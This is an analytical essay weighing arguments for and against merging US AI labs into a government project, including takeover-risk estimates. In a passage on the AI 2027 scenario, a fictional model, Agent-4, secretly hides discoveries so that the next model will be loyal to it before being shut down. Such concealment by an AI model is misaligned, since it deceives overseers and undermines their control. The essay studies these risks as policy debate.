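| OODA Loop | No | Good, so losing it is the objection | Makes no difference | Yes |

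The opponents in this table often expect the same outcome but disagree about whether it is good. The commission and the reader who answered the online proposal both expect government money to speed AI up, which the commission wants and the reader fears. Wentworth and OODA Loop both expect central control to slow AI down. OODA Loop considers this a loss, but a person worried about superhuman AI might consider it a benefit.

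### Aschenbrenner's fast project with an option to wait

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction, but he also recommends a government AGI project, calling it the only sane option. He expects the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, once officials realize that superintelligence could decide wars. He thinks it need not be literal nationalization and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, the cloud companies would join them, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

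He wants this project to be fast and also able to wait. It would bring together the West's best scientists and every GPU it could find, which he thinks would produce a clear lead over authoritarian countries. The project could then "spend some of our lead" on safety problems, so the two aims are consistent.

Aschenbrenner is much less sure that anyone would use the lead. In one passage, he imagines officials considering a three-month delay in training their next model because of ambiguous signs that it may be dangerous. They then learn that China has stolen their weights and is racing ahead. He doesn't say what they should do, and admits he isn't confident a government project would handle such choices competently. In the earlier example, a lab that used only three months of a 12-month lead did worse than the companies it replaced. Aschenbrenner therefore supports only a weak form of premise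 5, in which a single lab could slow down and, he hopes, serious people would be in charge of it.

His conclusion would hold even if the lab never paused. He thinks security alone is, in some sense, enough reason for a government project, because a company's precautions don't help once a less careful country has stolen its model. He also argues that the chief executive of a private lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government.

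His argument about the chain of command has a weakness he partly acknowledges. He trusts the government with superintelligence because laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries. But he also notes that a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help, because AI would already have replaced most of them. An AI that can replace a lab's staff might also replace many of the officials and soldiers whose refusal he relies on.

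Aschenbrenner comes close to premise 1 when he writes that in the first dangerous period the task "will not be to build cool products". Companies would develop civilian uses afterward, as Boeing did when it used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner. But he doesn't claim that products slow the labs down now. His project would also do much besides research, including defending against hacking, drones and engineered diseases, and replacing most of the US arsenal. That work could take as many chips and engineers from research as serving customers does today.

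He relies on premise 6 more openly. Private labs would have to coordinate to use their lead for safety, and he expects at least some of them to put safety aside. He thinks regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but expects the decisive year to be more like a war, with officials making hard choices every week on poor information.

Timing is now the biggest problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. He wanted the government to start a couple of years early so that it could tighten security, prepare officials and build a working merged lab. He warned that the result would be far more chaotic if it stepped in only at the very end. He knew that governments start slowly. Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 from the committee that first looked into an atomic bomb, and Leo Szilard believed that official slowness had delayed the project by at least a year. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that by May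 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated the trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. If AI reaches the critical threshold in 2027, only the late, chaotic version of his plan is still possible.

### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

In the slowdown ending by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the pause comes before consolidation. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-4 that speeds up AI research 70-fold. In the fall of 2027, the committee that oversees the company votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut off communication among Agent-4's copies, find that it has been hiding discoveries to make the next model loyal to itself, and shut it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research only 20-fold, but people can follow its reasoning because it thinks in English.

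By November a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is catching up. The president uses the Defense Production Act only then, closing the projects of the five trailing American companies and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. By the earlier formula, this 2.5-fold increase equals about eight months of growth if compute grows fourfold a year. The leaders of the closed companies accept token payments and don't sue, because they get a place in the merged project. The story therefore leaves out most of the delay that a hostile takeover would cause.

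This order of events is awkward for people who defend consolidation as a way to slow down. OpenBrain pauses while it still has American competitors, which premise 6 rules out, although public pressure and a committee with power over the company help bring the pause about. Consolidation then restores the speed OpenBrain lost by being cautious. When the merged project builds superintelligence in April 2028, some people beg for more time, but the project continues because DeepCent is close behind. Even with five times DeepCent's compute after the consolidation, OpenBrain has no time to spare when a mistake would be most dangerous. People keep control of the AI in this ending because the alignment work that began during the pause succeeds.

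The vote for the first pause was also close. If two members of the committee had changed their votes, OpenBrain would have kept using Agent-4. A supermajority rule like the one Hastings-Woodhouse recommends would have made the pause more secure. If continuing had required seven of the ten votes, any four members could have forced a pause.

Kokotajlo and colleagues present *AI 2027* as a forecast, not a recommendation, so most of its consolidation shows what they thought a frightened government might do. Their group later recommended a verified deal between the United States and China in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the plan, emphasize that it would use a cautious decade to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. They describe *AI 2027* as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, so they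 don't treat even the slowdown ending as a success. Kokotajlo's group thus agrees with the critics that AI needs more time, but its plan keeps several companies.

### Arguments that need the lab to slow down

The online proposal depends on premise 5 more than Aschenbrenner's argument does. It begins by claiming that whoever builds AGI first wins everything, so companies put capabilities ahead of safety for fear of coming second. It argues that merging the companies would improve their combined capabilities and remove much of the competition. The new agency would then worry less about losing and could spend a larger share of its time on alignment.

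But an agency that spends a larger share of its effort on safety can still do less safety work in total if it builds AGI sooner. Suppose the companies would need 30 months to build AGI and would put 10% of their effort into safety, which equals three months of everyone's work. An agency that doubled the share to 20% would do four months' worth if it took 20 months, but only 2.8 months' worth if it took 14. To match the companies, the agency would have to increase the share by at least the same factor as its speed, or stop other work for a while. A merger makes these options possible, but someone would still have to choose one.

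The reader who answered the proposal agreed that a merger could increase investment in AI, but saw this as a disadvantage. The US government spent about $6 trillion a year, 30 times as much as Google's parent company, Alphabet. The reader also feared that a race between countries would be more hostile than one between companies, and perhaps violent. The government also had much less expertise in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) than the leading labs, and cared about it less.

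The proposer suggested that the United States could welcome talented people from every country and publicly promise how it would use AGI. The reader answered that the government's most prominent message on AI was that it wanted to stay ahead of China. Both expected a well-funded agency but disagreed about whether it would still have a rival to fear. The objection about money has since weakened, as the reader expected, because the companies' own spending has grown so much, but the objection about China has not weakened.

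Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* ranks political feasibility first among such a project's goals and at least a short monopoly second, partly because a monopoly would let the project pause. A project that never paused would lose much of its purpose, although it could still use its monopoly to ban some dangerous uses of AI.

The commenter who compared AGI projects to draws from an urn also relies on the merged lab holding back, because each new system is a draw. If five companies each build two systems a year, they make ten draws. With an independent 5% risk per draw, the chance of at least one dangerous system that year is 40%. A merged lab that builds one a month makes 12 draws, which raises the chance to 46%. If it builds one every three months, the chance is 19%. The commenter did ask for a tightly controlled process, without which consolidation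 could increase the risk.

### Arguments about winning and ownership

The 2024 commission wanted speed for its own sake. In the passage Hastings-Woodhouse quotes, it calls for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A pause would set such a program back, except perhaps when the United States was already far ahead. The commission's conclusion would hold even if the lab could never slow down, but not if government involvement slowed American AI. That helps explain why the commission preferred contracts with several companies to a merger.

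Other politicians have considered going further. While Mark Warner chaired the Senate intelligence committee, he wondered aloud whether merging OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google would serve national security, noting that the country had run one Manhattan Project, not three.

One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post thought a government in a hurry would avoid a merger. The commenter agreed with Wentworth that bureaucracy would slow a central project, and expected the incoming Trump administration to believe this whether or not it was true. A "Manhattan Project" would then probably mean light government involvement and more money for companies that were still racing each other, which the commenter considered the fastest way to AGI. If the commenter is right, the governments most likely to consolidate would be those that cared about something other than speed, which would make premise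 5 more plausible for the labs they created.

Davidson and Hadshar's side thought a government was much more likely to centralize AI development to beat China than to make AI safe, because politicians already talked so much about beating China. When a reader raised the possibility of centralizing for safety, they agreed that it would change the analysis. No government has yet consolidated its labs, so the evidence so far is consistent with either motive. A supporter of consolidation therefore needs to say who would do it and why, because the same merger could produce a cautious or a hasty lab depending on the government.

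Schneier and Sanders argue for public ownership on economic grounds. They argue that the best models are close to interchangeable and lose their value within months, so OpenAI and Anthropic may never earn enough to satisfy investors. If investors give up on the companies, they think the public should keep what is useful. One part of each company would develop products under public management, like a national laboratory, and another would run the computers like an electric or water utility. Staff would earn civil-service pay. Competing companies would also no longer each pay for ever-larger training runs to impress investors.

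Schneier and Sanders would limit training, but mainly because of its cost and environmental impact. They consider AGI a fanciful goal, so their argument doesn't require a lead or a plan for using one. It would still hold if the agencies could not pause, because people would still want the products. It would be weaker if superhuman AI were possible soon. They acknowledge that private labs may remain and hire away anyone who dislikes the lower pay. Those labs could continue to pursue AGI while the public agencies improved existing services. The result might be a slow public lab alongside fast private ones, which would do nothing to reduce racing.

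An earlier essay on Schneier's website, *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, made a similar case that didn't depend on a market collapse. It called for a government-directed program to develop reusable models in the public interest, so that private companies would not have exclusive control of AI. Because such a program would compete with private companies rather than replace them, its supporters can favor it whatever they think about consolidation.

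Ackerman's case depends even less on speed. If AI is a weapon of mass destruction, as he argues, then oligarchs should not own it, whether it takes two years to build or ten. Someone who agreed with him could still worry that confiscating the companies would produce a faster or more dangerous lab, because his reason for taking them from their owners doesn't settle what the new owner should do with them.

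Another argument for consolidation is based on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and that superintelligence matters too much to national security for this to continue. But improving security doesn't necessarily require merging the labs.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively argues that if the first AGI project were to grow into a world government, it should be under government leadership from the start. Its reasons are that corporate boards were not designed to govern political power, and that a private company's AGI would by default follow the company's chief executive or rules. This reasoning would apply equally to fast and slow projects.

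### Davidson and Hadshar's objection

Davidson and Hadshar start from the same concern about power and tentatively reject consolidation. They mainly compare a single project with several competing ones that can expose one another's misconduct, while *AGI and World Government* compares a government-led project with a private one. The two views are compatible, since a government could closely supervise several projects. Aschenbrenner disagrees with Davidson and Hadshar more directly. He points out that countries control nuclear weapons through one chain of command rather than letting many companies have their own arsenals.

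Davidson and Hadshar doubt all three premises about the pace of AI development that supporters of consolidation rely on. They expect China to race harder after consolidation, think the public lab might find it hard to pause, and consider it feasible to regulate competing American companies. They don't expect consolidation to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* also lists ways this best guess could be wrong, several of which are the supporters' premises. China might lack the chips to respond. Regulation might fail, since good rules are hard to write for such a new field. Perhaps only a single project can be secure enough, or perhaps someone can design one with reliable limits on its power. Davidson and Hadshar say that no one should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

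It also matters that they put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they describe as lower than many people's estimates. One reader thought their whole argument depended on this estimate, because it matters less which people hold power if the AI is likely to take it from all of them.

Whether consolidation reduces overall risk depends on how likely an AI takeover would be without it. As a rough illustration, suppose consolidation cuts the chance of a takeover by a quarter but adds three percentage points to the chance of a dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The break-even point is then a 12% chance of takeover. If the chance is 8%, consolidation removes two points of risk and adds three. If it is 40%, consolidation removes ten points and adds three, so it is clearly worthwhile.

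But Davidson and Hadshar's side replied that the case for centralizing would remain unclear even if a takeover were much more likely, partly because racing with China could get worse. They doubted the calculation's assumption that consolidation would cut the risk of a takeover by a quarter. If consolidation doesn't reduce that risk, it fails whether the risk is 8% or 40%. The reader was therefore disputing the size of the risk, while Davidson and Hadshar's side was disputing the size of the cut, which depends on premises 4 to 6.

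Speed can also affect their worry about concentrated power. In a footnote, they describe a case where separate American companies get so far ahead that the United States could dominate the world. Merging the companies into a single project would leave power less concentrated if it slowed the American effort enough for China to remain powerful. They give this case little weight because it requires several things to go a particular way.

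Supporters of consolidation would be in a more uncomfortable position if pooling made the American lab much faster. The lab would have more time to pause, but whoever controlled it would also have more power over everyone else. The long lead that the safety case depends on therefore also strengthens Davidson and Hadshar's main objection. They could accept that a public lab would be fast, have no close rival and pause for a year, and still think that nobody should have that much power.

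They think the choice between one project and several matters less than the difference between a good and a bad version of either. So they would rather work on measures that help in both cases, such as better protection for model weights and ways to stop developers from giving an AI secret loyalties.

### Critics who expect a slower lab

Wentworth commented briefly on a big slowdown without saying whether it counted for or against consolidation. Davidson and Hadshar had presented bureaucracy as a reason a merger might not increase the American lead, but they took Wentworth to mean that slower progress would give everyone more time to solve alignment.

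The same slowdown can support either side because it delays superhuman AI but also shrinks the lead over China. People who care mostly about when superhuman AI arrives will welcome it, but those who care mostly about who gets there first, or about having enough of a lead to slow down near the end, will not. Wentworth's point also has an advantage over the other arguments for consolidation, because a badly organized lab would be slow under any president, even if no official chose caution.

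O'Rourke agreed with Wentworth about the direction and gave other reasons. Companies already have strong commercial incentives to build AGI, and modern capital markets can fund very large projects. Nobody knows exactly how the first AGI will work, so it helps to have several well-run companies trying to find out.

Free-market critics also expect a slower lab, but they see that as a drawback. OODA Loop criticizes a model based on the Atomic Energy Commission, in which the federal government would own AI infrastructure and private companies would operate it. It argues that history favors letting companies experiment freely and markets decide what succeeds. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post compared a single project to the Soviet planned economy, which suffered from a lack of competition and inflexible plans.

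These critics' argument that a public lab would be slow is good against a lab meant to produce better AI sooner, but weak against one meant to make AI safer, since a supporter could agree and want to build the lab for that reason. To persuade such a supporter, the critics would also have to argue that China would overtake the lab, or that a lab that wastes time on paperwork is also bad at safety.

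Critics who call a public lab too fast and critics who call it too slow can both be right only if they mean different periods. That is possible, since a merger would probably slow research at first and speed it up later. An opponent who uses both arguments should say which period matters.

### Who worries about a lab without products

None of the five critics in the table argues that a public lab would be dangerous because it had no products to distract it. Their reasons for expecting a faster lab are pooled chips, public money or rivalry between countries, and their reasons for expecting a slower one are management, bureaucracy and the loss of competition. Premise 1 is therefore a small part of the published debate, though a critic could easily use it.

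Aschenbrenner, who supports a national project, states most clearly that products would stop mattering. Davidson, who is skeptical of consolidation, designed his Pre-Training Project to leave products to other companies. If dropping products speeds up research, his proposal for addressing concentrated power would give critics more reason to worry about speed.

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post expected monopoly prices and lower pay to bring AGI sooner. That danger depends on the lab continuing to sell products to customers, which is the opposite of premise 1.

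The same commenter added that a single project might be much easier to stop, because fewer people would have to be convinced to pause. Davidson and Hadshar's side agreed. The commenter also noted that the government might be able to stop several companies just as easily if it already regulated them all heavily. The commenter therefore gave a reason to fear a fast public lab, the usual reply and the main objection to that reply, and saw no contradiction among them.
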